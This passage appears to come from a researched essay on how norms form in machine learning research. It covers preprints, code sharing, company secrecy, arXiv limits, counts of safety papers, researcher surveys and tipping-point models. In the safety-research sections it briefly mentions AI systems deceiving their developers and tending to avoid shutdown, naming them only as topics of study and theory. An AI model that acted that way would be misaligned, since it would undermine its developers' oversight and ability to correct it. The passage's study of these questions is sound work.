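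These numbers are weak evidence of how common each reason is. The researchers recruited people through direct emails and the social network X, so the sample wasn't random. Even in a random sample, nine out of fifteen would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about a third to five-sixths. The counts also record only who brought up a subject, not how much it influenced them. But the interviews do provide a plausible account of how the practice sustains itself. An author loses little by waiting for a conference if nobody else posts early, but may lose credit for the idea once rivals do. Each person who starts posting early therefore increases the pressure on the rest.

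Interviewees described lost credit, rather than colleagues' disapproval, as the penalty for waiting to post. Some early posting may therefore not be a social norm by Bicchieri's definition. An author who posts only to avoid being scooped is responding to what others do, and doesn't need to care what they think she should do. Such a practice can be as stable as a norm, but reformers can't assume that people hold it as a moral commitment.

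### Code as a by-product and as a cause

Uploading a finished paper takes little work, but releasing usable code takes more because the author has to clean it up, document it and answer questions from strangers. Releasing code also gives rivals a working version of the method.

In 2007 Cheng Soon Ong, Mikio Braun and Soeren Sonnenburg proposed that JMLR publish open source software, which anyone may read, change and reuse. In a position paper with 13 others, *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning*, they argued that researchers built good methods but rarely shared the programs because careers rewarded papers. They wanted journals to review software and publish short articles about it, to give its developers something colleagues could cite. JMLR created a section for such software. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca,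 2026) reports that the section still requires the code, full documentation and installation instructions.

The campaign identified the obstacle, but its section could reward only a small number of software projects. Other developments made sharing easier for everyone. GitHub, a website for storing and jointly editing code, opened in 2008. Free libraries such as scikit-learn, described in a 2011 JMLR article, gave researchers standard versions of common methods, so they had less code to write and others could run it more easily. Google released its deep learning library TensorFlow in 2015, and Facebook released PyTorch in 2017. The companies had commercial reasons for this, since outsiders found bugs and students arrived already trained on their tools.

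In 2018 volunteers launched Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to code and to tables of benchmark results. Anyone could add a link or a score, even for a paper they hadn't worked on. The site probably strengthened the habit of sharing code, because readers could see which papers came with code and authors could see that their rivals had shared theirs.

The site joined Facebook's AI division in 2019, promising to stay a "neutral, open and free resource". Researchers came to rely on it as a shared record, but one company could stop maintaining it, and in mid-2025 it disappeared. López-Moreno and colleagues write that some of the information can't be fully recovered, including old benchmark tables and links to independent versions of published methods. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, offered a successor that lists results only for models publicly available on its own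 platform.

As models grew, code alone became less useful to researchers who couldn't afford to train a large language model themselves, so they wanted the trained weights too. Google published the weights of its language model BERT in 2018, which let others adapt it to their own tasks at a small fraction of the original training cost. Meta made its Llama 2 models widely available in 2023. Mark Zuckerberg said the following year that giving models away didn't undercut Meta's revenue because, unlike some of its rivals, Meta didn't depend on selling access to them.

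### Companies publish less

The same reasoning led companies that did sell access to publish less. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing possible misuse, but eventually published the full weights. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the computing power and data used, and the training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake.

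Google began restricting publication around the same time. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, the head of its AI research, had told staff that they would publish findings only after the company had turned them into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was waiting six months before releasing generative AI papers that it considered strategic.

It is hard to tell how much of this secrecy was about safety, because a company worried about misuse and a company worried about competitors would both keep quiet about how they trained their best model. They should differ on findings that help with safety and have little commercial value, which only the company worried about misuse would have a reason to share.

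The retreat was also only partial. Some companies, such as China's DeepSeek, still publish the weights of their strongest models as well as reports and conference papers. But many stopped sharing the information a rival would need to build the same models. Researchers at companies had shared such details while there was little money in the results and a reputation for openness helped to attract colleagues. Once a method could be worth billions, the gain from secrecy outweighed the norm of sharing.

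### Limits on arXiv

arXiv tightened its rules for a different reason. According to Sigurðsson, it originally ran on reputation. Authors posted a paper when they thought it was ready, knowing that colleagues would notice if it was wrong. Volunteer moderators could often approve a submission after glancing at the title and abstract, partly because they knew the people involved. This depended on authors who cared what those colleagues thought, and on papers taking a long time to write. AI tools removed the second condition, and many of the new submitters did not meet the first.

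In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It said many of the reviews it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies". 404 Media overstated the change by reporting it as a complete ban on such papers.

Since January 21, 2026, people posting to arXiv for the first time have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. Before that, an email address from a university or similar institution was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs its editorial council, said the aim was to reduce fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026).

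Later in 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who leave unchecked AI text in their papers, such as a chatbot's offer to make further changes. After the ban, they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted, as Thomas Dietterich explains in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. Dietterich, who defended this requirement, had earlier campaigned for open publishing, signing the 2001 resignation letter and helping draft the 2017 statement against the *Nature* journal.

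The cap of two submissions a month followed on October 1. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had quadrupled since September 2016, when there were 9,869, and those of September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support requests. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so according to the astronomy blog telescoper (2026), large collaborations will probably get around it by taking turns submitting.

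Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap of two submissions a month ties the pace of science to the free time of volunteer moderators. Researchers who use AI to run analyses overnight may honestly produce more papers than that, and rejected submissions count toward the limit. Her objection is reasonable for those researchers, but someone has to screen the papers, and she accepts that the load on moderators is a hard problem. Little has changed for most established authors, who can still post an ordinary research paper without waiting for peer review.

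### Who started each norm, and who paid

| Norm | Who started it | Cost to the individual | Return to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | DARPA managers, for their grantees; later students and researchers who shared datasets | Time, and the risk of a public defeat | Funding, quick feedback, evidence that could persuade a hostile reviewer |
| Preprints | Physicists; machine learning researchers copied them | Very little work, but errors become public and reviewers may learn the author's name | Earlier credit, readers and citations |
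| Shared code | Authors of free libraries, the 2007 campaigners, and companies | Cleaning up and supporting the code, and a lost head start | Users, citations and outside fixes, but many of the benefits go to others |

Preprints became normal in machine learning without a campaign, because authors benefited from posting their papers even if nobody else posted theirs. A free flagship journal would benefit everyone, but the first authors to publish there risked their careers, so it took a campaign in which well-known researchers moved together. They had to make that decision only once, because the new journal's prestige then gave others a reason to publish there.

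Sharing code takes new effort with every paper. The practice spread furthest where tools reduced that effort or where a popular library made its authors well known. Company laboratories abandoned it where secrecy became more valuable. Careful safety work resembles code sharing more than preprinting, because the researcher has to do extra work each time and other people get most of the benefit.

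## What published papers and surveys reveal about researchers' priorities

Researchers may want the field to do more safety work than they are willing to do themselves. What they say they want in surveys may therefore differ from what they publish, as measured by counts of papers.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how far researchers had converged on the same benchmark datasets, using records from the Papers with Code website for 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition.

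Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if papers on a task use every dataset equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, used by 12, 5, 2 and 1 papers. The six pairs of datasets differ by 7, 10, 11, 3, 4 and 1 uses, an average of 6. The datasets average 5 uses each. The Gini coefficient is the average difference divided by twice the average number of uses, so here it is 6/10, or 0.60.

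By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. South Africa, the country with the most unequal incomes in the World Bank's figures, was at 0.63. Concentration had risen by about 0.11 since 2015, after adjusting for the size and age of each task, though it rose less in language research than elsewhere. Across the website, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

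Researchers kept making new datasets, but their colleagues often ignored them and borrowed well-known ones from other tasks. Only about 7 percent of papers on generating images tested their methods on data built for that task. In an interview for AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch suggested that an author may know of a more suitable dataset but use a famous one to make the paper look legitimate. If so, authors are following a norm by choosing the data they think reviewers expect. But cost could produce much the same pattern. Few organizations can collect driving data for autonomous cars, for instance, so everyone else has to use theirs.

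These figures stop before language models took over much of the field. Many of those models are tested on dozens of tasks, so concentration within a single task matters less. Nobody can simply rerun the count, because Papers with Code no longer exists. In 2021, NeurIPS opened a separate track for dataset papers, which gives researchers more credit for building datasets. Koch and colleagues welcomed it but doubted it would be enough, since a shortage of new datasets wasn't the main problem.

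### What authors present as valuable

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, and noted every quality that each paper presented as desirable. They began with a list of ethical principles and user rights, then added other values as they found them.

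Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers, generalization (working on new data) in 89, efficiency in 84 and novelty in 77. None of the papers mentioned autonomy or justice, and about two-thirds didn't mention a social need the work might serve. One paper discussed possible harms, another mentioned them in passing, and the other 98 left them out.

Different readers might have labeled some sentences differently. Pairs of annotators checked 40 percent of the papers and agreed 87 percent of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most values are absent from most sentences. Corrected for chance, their agreement on the values in each paper was 0.45, where 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, but a result as lopsided as 98 to 2 depends little on fine judgments. The paper also argues that researchers define values such as performance in ways that concentrate power. This claim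 is harder to check because it depends on how one interprets the passages.

An author who leaves harms out of a paper may still worry about them. Conference papers have little space, and as Birhane and colleagues point out, authors write to persuade reviewers from their own community. The results are therefore better evidence of what authors thought their colleagues would reward than of what they cared about themselves. They are still useful for studying norms, because norms depend on such expectations.

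The newest of these papers date from 2019, a year before NeurIPS began to require statements about a paper's wider impact, so the figure for harms would be higher today. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) covers a slightly later period and far more papers. The study used word lists to detect ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. AI authors in fields such as computer vision still stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, while authors in interdisciplinary computing fields were more likely to mention openness. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade. Researchers may have broadened their priorities, or just learned to advertise their work more explicitly.

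Word lists also miss values that are only implied. Jiang and colleagues found that authors more often imply a value than name it, for example by writing that they "propose a technique" when they mean that it is new. Birhane's team had tried automatic labeling and rejected it because it missed implied values.

### How many papers are about safety?

The latest count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. It used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019 into four categories, based on their titles and abstracts: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; and truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The safety category covered the risks of the most advanced systems and of misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its share of accepted papers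 rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026, not yet counting that year's NeurIPS.

Other counts give quite different results. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, used a much broader definition of safety. Its *How we define AI safety* includes any research focused on making AI systems do their job with minimal side effects in real use, such as work on biased data, explainability and robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs). Yet ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put safety at only about 2 percent of AI research from 2018 to 2023. The share is small partly because ETO compared safety papers with all AI articles in English, not just those from leading conferences. Its guidelines also made a paper less likely to count as safety research if it relied heavily on benchmark gains to show its worth, as much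 machine learning research does.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* searched papers at the main general conferences for keywords related to "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as security and safety. Papers with these keywords made up about 8 percent of the total in 2025, a share that had been flat since 2019.

| Count | What it included | Compared with | Result |
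|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Risks of advanced AI and misalignment, as judged by a language model | Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| ETO | Anything focused on AI working as intended without side effects | All AI articles in English | About 2% for 2018–2023 |
| Stanford HAI | Keywords for privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | Accepted papers at AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | About 8% in 2025, flat since 2019 |

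Safety's share of papers at the leading conferences either rose 25-fold or barely changed, depending on the definition of safety. Stanford's narrower category of security and safety roughly quadrupled, from 162 papers in 2019 to 641 in 2025, but the conferences grew about as fast. The LessWrong count includes only 9 safety papers for 2019. Its classifier probably put much of the older work on hostile inputs under reliability, whereas it counts attacks on today's chatbots as safety. Some of the 25-fold rise may therefore come from researchers asking similar questions about a new kind of system. But the rise is too large for that to explain all of it, and some topics, such as models that deceive their developers, are almost entirely new.

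The largest areas in the LessWrong count have uses besides safety. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, had 657 papers, and it also appeals to scientific curiosity. Training models to behave as intended had 457, and it also makes chatbots easier to sell. Control, which tries to limit the damage a model could do even if it were working against its developers, had nine. Conference papers leave out much safety work that appears only in preprints, reports and blog posts, and this affects some topics more than others. Still, we would expect this pattern if researchers mostly do safety work when it also helps their careers or their employers.

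Most of the growth in safety research came from outside the groups that started it. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to an organization or funder that specializes in safety. By 2026, only 150 of 954 did. We can't tell from these counts whether the research spread because researchers came to think it important, or because language models became the field's main subject and their failures made good papers.

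Counts are even harder to interpret for companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 analysis of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns that publications may have little to do with what one wants to know. A company that publishes its safety research and keeps its best training methods secret will look more devoted to safety than it is. Companies' choices about which scores to publish may be more revealing. Stanford HAI reports that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few publish them on responsible AI benchmarks.

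### What researchers tell surveys

In the fall of 2019, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues emailed about 3,000 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) responded. Of those, 68 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority, and 59 percent agreed that institutions in the field should review work for potential harms before publication. Support for sharing research was highest for describing a method in general terms, lower for releasing code, and lowest for releasing the trained model.

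AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers about safety research, which it defined as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. The share who wanted it to have more priority rose from 49 percent of 352 respondents in 2016 to 69 percent of 738 in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports that 70 percent of 2,778 respondents wanted the same in late 2023. Response rates fell over the three surveys, from 21 percent to 17 percent and then 15 percent.

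If these samples are comparable, stated support rose between 2016 and 2019 and then leveled off. Safety papers remained rare until 2024, when their share nearly tripled in a year. By then language models were in wide use, which gave researchers something concrete to test. A sudden change of opinion probably didn't cause the increase.

*Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports a survey that University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The survey reached 4,260 researchers, 71 percent of whom had doctorates, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Karanam's summary from the university's team, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes that the researchers were mostly not concerned about that threat. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, by contrast, half the respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction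 or something similarly permanent at 5 percent or more. Both results can be true, since someone can think a disaster has a 5 percent chance and still worry more about problems AI is already causing.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as avoiding being shut down. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about them.

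Specialists are also hard to survey. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked experts on AI reliability and security which research deserved priority, and got 53 responses despite extensive outreach. Because the answers were anonymous, its organizers couldn't check whether respondents had favored their own research areas.

### Who doesn't answer

Low response rates matter if opinions affect who replies. In Zhang's survey, 17 percent responded and 68 percent of those wanted more priority for safety, so about 12 percent of the people invited expressed this view. Support among everyone invited could be anywhere from 12 percent, if all the nonrespondents disagreed, to 95 percent, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, since most people who ignore a survey are probably just busy, but the survey alone isn't enough to determine where in that range the true figure lies.

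The researcher Thomas Dietterich was among the roughly 20,000 people invited to the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but he read the questions and declined because of them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that asking people for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many skeptics also declined, the survey overstates concern about such risks and perhaps support for safety research too.

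### Stated belief and behavior

If the surveys are roughly right, about two-thirds of researchers in 2019 wanted safety to have more priority. Yet by the LessWrong count, only 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted that year were about safety. This doesn't make the researchers hypocrites, because their answers were about the whole field and didn't commit them to anything. They could want more safety research without doing it themselves.

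Whether researchers want "more" safety research also depends on how much there already is. Someone who thinks 5 percent of papers should be about safety would have asked for more in 2023, when the share was 1.5 percent, and for less in 2026. It would be better to ask researchers what share they want and how much of their own time they would give up for it.

The habit of posting preprints is compatible with support for reviewing work before publication. A researcher can favor a review that applies to everyone and still post at once, because waiting while others post risks losing credit for the idea.

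Scientists in other fields also report a gap between ideals and behavior. In 2002 Melissa Anderson, Brian Martinson and Raymond De Vries surveyed 3,247 American scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health, and they published the results in *Normative Dissonance in Science* (2007). About half of the mid-career scientists they contacted responded, as did a somewhat smaller share of the younger ones. The researchers described Merton's norms, such as sharing findings, alongside their opposites, such as keeping findings secret to protect one's lead. They asked scientists what people in their field should do, what they did themselves, and what their colleagues typically did.

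Most of the scientists surveyed endorsed the norms. They rated their own behavior as somewhat worse than their ideals and their colleagues' behavior as much worse. On average, they thought other scientists broke the norms more than they followed them, especially in competitive fields.

These answers can't all be accurate, because the respondents are one another's colleagues. If most of them behave fairly well, the typical colleague does too. They flattered themselves, misjudged their colleagues, or probably did some of both. People notice a rival who hides data more readily than one who shares it, and they know the excuses for their own lapses. The results don't establish which error was larger, and the survey didn't cover machine learning.

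### How a majority can favor what few people do

A practice that most researchers favor can stay rare if they misjudge what their colleagues want. Imagine 100 researchers, 70 of whom would like papers to include a section on how the system might fail. Each of the 70 would write one if they thought at least half their colleagues wanted to see it. But none of them has ever read such a section, so they guess that only 30 colleagues want one. Nobody writes one, and the next year's papers seem to confirm the guess. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The Oregon landlords who underestimated one another's tolerance are a real example. Newcomers to machine learning who read papers that never mention harm could similarly underestimate how many of their colleagues want it discussed.

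The 70 researchers might know that most colleagues agree with them but still leave the section out because it takes two weeks and a competitor could publish first. Or they might not like the idea enough to act on it.

To tell these explanations apart, a survey would have to ask researchers whether they favor the practice, what share of their colleagues they think favor it, and how many others would have to adopt it before they did. Zhang's and AI Impacts' headline results cover only the first question. If 70 percent favor the practice and the average guess is 30 percent, researchers are underestimating their colleagues' support. The survey would also need a high response rate. If supporters are more likely to reply, the survey will overstate support, and researchers who guessed correctly will seem to have underestimated it. A conference could reduce this problem by asking the questions when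 authors submit their papers.

Even if researchers do misjudge how many colleagues agree with them, that might not be what holds them back. The organizers could tell a random half of the authors the real number, then compare the two groups' papers at the next deadline. If the informed authors write more about failures, correcting the misunderstanding helps. If they don't, the obstacle may be weak interest, or too little time or credit for the work. They might also be waiting for others to go first, and a figure in an email may not convince them that anyone will.

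## Models and group experiments on how norms persist and change

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled a group in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. He used the model to show that a small difference can determine whether people who are waiting for others to go first all act at once or never act.

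He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will break a window unprompted. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one person is rioting, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins brings in the next, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would report a radical mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

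In general, if a share r of the group is acting now, the share acting in the next period is F(r), the proportion of people whose thresholds are r or lower. The process stops when F(r) equals r. The average threshold does not reliably predict where that happens. Granovetter also modeled a group of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around an average of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people rioted, but when it was just above that, nearly everyone did.

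A practice that most researchers favor can therefore stay rare even if they know exactly what their colleagues want, because nobody is willing to go first. A survey could ask researchers for their thresholds, but a small error in the answers could reverse the prediction of whether the practice will spread. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 gathered at random from a large city with evenly spread thresholds, about half the crowds would have at most one rioter. Two similar research communities could likewise develop different habits only because of who happened to be in them.

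### A worked tipping point

The following model is invented for illustration. Suppose a practice such as releasing code takes time that a researcher values at c, and brings her a benefit worth v whatever others do. If a share x of her colleagues follow the practice, she gains approval worth rx by following it too, and suffers disapproval worth sx if she doesn't. She follows it when v − c + rx is at least −sx, so x must be at least (c − v)/(r + s).

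With c = 3, v = 1, r = 4 and s = 4, the tipping point is 2/8, or 25 percent. If a smaller share of researchers follow the practice, each does better by not following it and it dies out, while if a larger share do, it spreads to everyone. If v is larger than c, people adopt the practice whether or not others do, which is roughly how preprints spread.

Suppose the practice is a month of safety testing before release. A laboratory that skips the month gains little on rivals who also skip it, but gets ahead of those who test. The model can represent this with a gain from not complying of a times x, which grows as more of the others comply. The tipping point becomes (c − v)/(r + s − a), which rises to 50 percent when a = 4 and to 100 percent when a = 6. When a is above 6, there is no tipping point. The table shows the payoffs for a = 0 and a = 9.

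| Share of others who follow | Payoff from following | Payoff from not following, a = 0 | Payoff from not following, a = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −1 | −1 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 2 | −4 | 5 |

When a = 9, every laboratory is better off if all of them test (2 each) than if none do (0 each). But each laboratory does better by skipping the test, whatever the others do, and the gain from skipping grows as more of them test. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and recruiting more enthusiasts doesn't solve it.

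The two cases also need different mandates. When a = 0, a conference could impose a penalty slightly above 2, wait until everyone complied, and then drop the penalty. The norm would survive because, once everyone complies, the payoff is 2 for following it and −4 for not following it. When a = 9, the penalty has to exceed 3 to keep everyone compliant, and compliance collapses once the conference lifts it. With a penalty of 2.5, compliance would stay at half.

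Not every safety measure belongs in the second case. Testing may raise v by catching faults that would have embarrassed the company. The gain from skipping a test also may not grow as others comply. A laboratory may feel the most pressure to hurry when its rivals are rushing. If so, it gives up less by testing when its rivals are careful, and a tipping point can exist. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI laboratories, so whether a given safety measure has a tipping point is an open question.

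More elaborate models support similar warnings. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) adds people's feelings about fairness to a threshold model. Depending on those feelings and on how much the practice costs, the same campaign can tip a population into adopting it, do very little, or provoke a backlash. Tipping is less likely when costs are high or when many people hate ending up worse off than those who don't contribute.

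### Committed minorities in the laboratory

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a small group could overturn an established convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the two names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

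The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups the confederates made up 21 percent of the total or less, and on average only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five they made up between 25 and 31 percent, and each time most of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to make most of the others switch.

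The researchers explain this sharp change with a model in which people remember about their last 12 partners and choose the name that most of them used. If 15 percent of a group uses the new name, someone with that memory will find it in the majority only about once in 1,500 times, by chance. At 25 percent this happens about once in 70 times. Each person who switches makes it likelier that others will, so at 25 percent the few early converts can start a cascade, whereas at 15 percent they soon switch back. In large groups the model puts the tipping point at 24.3 percent. (That this is close to the worked example is a coincidence.)

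Ten groups are enough to show that such a tipping point exists, but the percentage depends on the setting. Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 percent to be universal. In their model, a smaller minority can convert people with shorter memories. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) cites estimates from 3.5 to 40 percent for different kinds of social change. In its review, *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20 to 30 percent as typical for conventions but notes that the figure depends on who interacts with whom.

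One extension replaced the people with language models. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that a committed minority of 2 percent could be enough to change the convention in a group of agents running one model, while a group running another model needed 67 percent. A name that the model already tended to favor was harder to dislodge. These results show how much the threshold can vary when one option is more attractive than the other, but they aren't evidence of how researchers behave.

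In the naming game, both names were equally good, the new one took no more effort to type, and the confederates never stopped using it. A researcher who adopts a practice that takes extra work has to do that work for every paper, and may stop before anyone follows.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) came closer to this situation by leaving the first move to the participants. The researchers divided 1,020 people into 54 small societies, most of them with 20 members. In each round, members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then people's payoffs gradually switched until everyone would earn more from green. If the two people in a pair chose different colors, both paid a penalty. Each person's penalty grew with the number of people in the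 society choosing the other color, so the first people to switch paid the most.

If b is the extra reward for choosing the better color and p is the maximum penalty, the tipping point, as a share of the society, is 0.5 − 0.5b/p. It is 30 percent when b is 40 percent of p, and 43 percent when b is 14 percent of p. Some people will switch early because they expect to speed up the change. The researchers calculated that enough people would do so to tip a society if its tipping point was below about 35 percent, but rarely if it was higher. Their predictions of whether the norm would change were correct for 96 percent of the societies.

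Societies with a high tipping point could stay stuck with the blue norm even though everyone preferred green. Pluralistic ignorance can't explain this, because the participants knew how and when preferences would change. In one version of the experiment, they set the penalties themselves and set them too high, which kept the bad norm in place. If researchers do the same, reviewers who punish unusual papers may be preserving habits they would like to end. The participants who led the change tended to dislike conformity and to be more willing to take risks.

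Baronchelli, who helped design the naming experiment, points out that a group left to itself may settle on a norm that isn't the best available, because a chance lead in popularity often matters more than being modestly better.

### How selection can degrade methods

In all these models people choose what to do, but habits can also spread because the people who have them get the jobs. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories whose members never cheat or try to game the system. Each laboratory tests hypotheses, 10 percent of which are true, and can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. It detects a true effect 80 percent of the time. A laboratory that puts in more effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, mistakes fewer false hypotheses for true ones but also completes fewer studies.

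At the starting effort of 75, a laboratory begins a study in about 63 percent of periods and has a false positive rate of 5 percent. On average, 12.5 percent of its studies yield a publishable result, and about a third of those results are wrong. At the minimum effort, it begins a study in every period and has a false positive rate of 67 percent. On average, 68 percent of its studies then yield a publishable result, so it publishes almost nine times as many papers, but nearly nine in ten of those results are wrong.

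In each period an old laboratory closes and a new one opens, copying the methods of a successful laboratory with small random changes. Laboratories whose effort happens to be lower publish more, so more new laboratories copy them. Average effort falls to the minimum, even though nobody decides to be careless.

Replication did not stop effort from falling in Smaldino and McElreath's model. Replications were always publishable, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the value of the original paper. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. There were always some careless laboratories whose work was not checked, and these published the most.

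The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but not that science works this way. For empirical evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect) in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power for small effects was only 24 percent and had not improved despite decades of complaints. Selection for weak studies would produce this result, but ignorance or lack of money could also explain it.

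In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) independently rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found an error in the original program, which did not use each laboratory's own tendency to replicate. With the error corrected, laboratories briefly do almost nothing but replications, because these are always publishable and can be done carelessly. Eventually new but careless research brings greater rewards, and laboratories return to it. Effort still collapses, so the main conclusion holds.

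Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) used a similar model in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* to ask which reforms would slow the decline. Publishing negative results helped substantially only if they counted for almost as much as positive ones, and peer review only if it caught nearly every error. In terms of the four levels of change, very good but imperfect reviewing improved the published record by keeping many false results out of journals, but it left actual practice in laboratories as careless as before.

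Funding reforms worked better, although giving grants entirely at random was no better in the long run than giving them to the laboratories with the most papers. Giving about a fifth of grants to the most rigorous applicants and the rest at random benefited the whole community. A lottery that excluded only laboratories with false positive rates of at least 30 percent often cut the share of false results by 60 percent, compared with an unrestricted lottery. These reforms worked less well when grants were very large, because a laboratory that got one early could then publish enough to dominate.

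The result is probably too optimistic. This version of the model left out the extra time that rigorous work takes, and Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that including it would probably make the reforms less effective. Funders would also have to judge which laboratories are rigorous, which is hard.

Unlike the simulated laboratories, machine learning has some protection against careless work. Researchers can compare methods directly on shared test sets, and the rankings have mostly held up on new data. These tests help check claims that one method beats another, but they help much less with claims that nobody scores, such as an explanation of why a method works or an assurance that a system is safe. If hiring committees count papers, we should expect carelessness to spread mostly in work that makes these unscored claims.

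### Do fields change when leading figures die?

The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If norms changed this way too, reformers could do little except wait.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the narrow subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research, with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, papers in the subfield by the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. After five years, the increase had made up for the decline.

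Most of the new papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. These papers addressed its main questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and they were unusually influential. The number of papers by noncollaborators in the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent.

The stars don't seem to have blocked outsiders deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on government grant panels, and only three edited journals. Outsiders were probably reluctant to challenge someone so prominent, since the effect was larger for the most accomplished stars. A star's collaborators may also have discouraged newcomers after the death, especially if they sat on grant panels, but these results are less certain.

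The study is good evidence that prominent scientists influence who enters their field, but weak evidence that fields change mainly through deaths. The 8.6 percent increase is modest, and it measures the effect of a death, not how much a field would have changed anyway. The outsiders didn't publish more in total, so their work in the star's subfield partly replaced work elsewhere. Earlier studies had found little support for Planck's claim that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. The study measured publications and didn't examine norms such as sharing data or checking results.

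Norms can change without a new generation of researchers, as they have in machine learning. Speech researchers who had objected to DARPA's tests later ran tests themselves every hour, and deep learning took over within a few years of 2012. In both cases, existing researchers changed their habits because the new ones brought funding or better results. Young researchers may still be easier to persuade.

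### A field split between universities and companies

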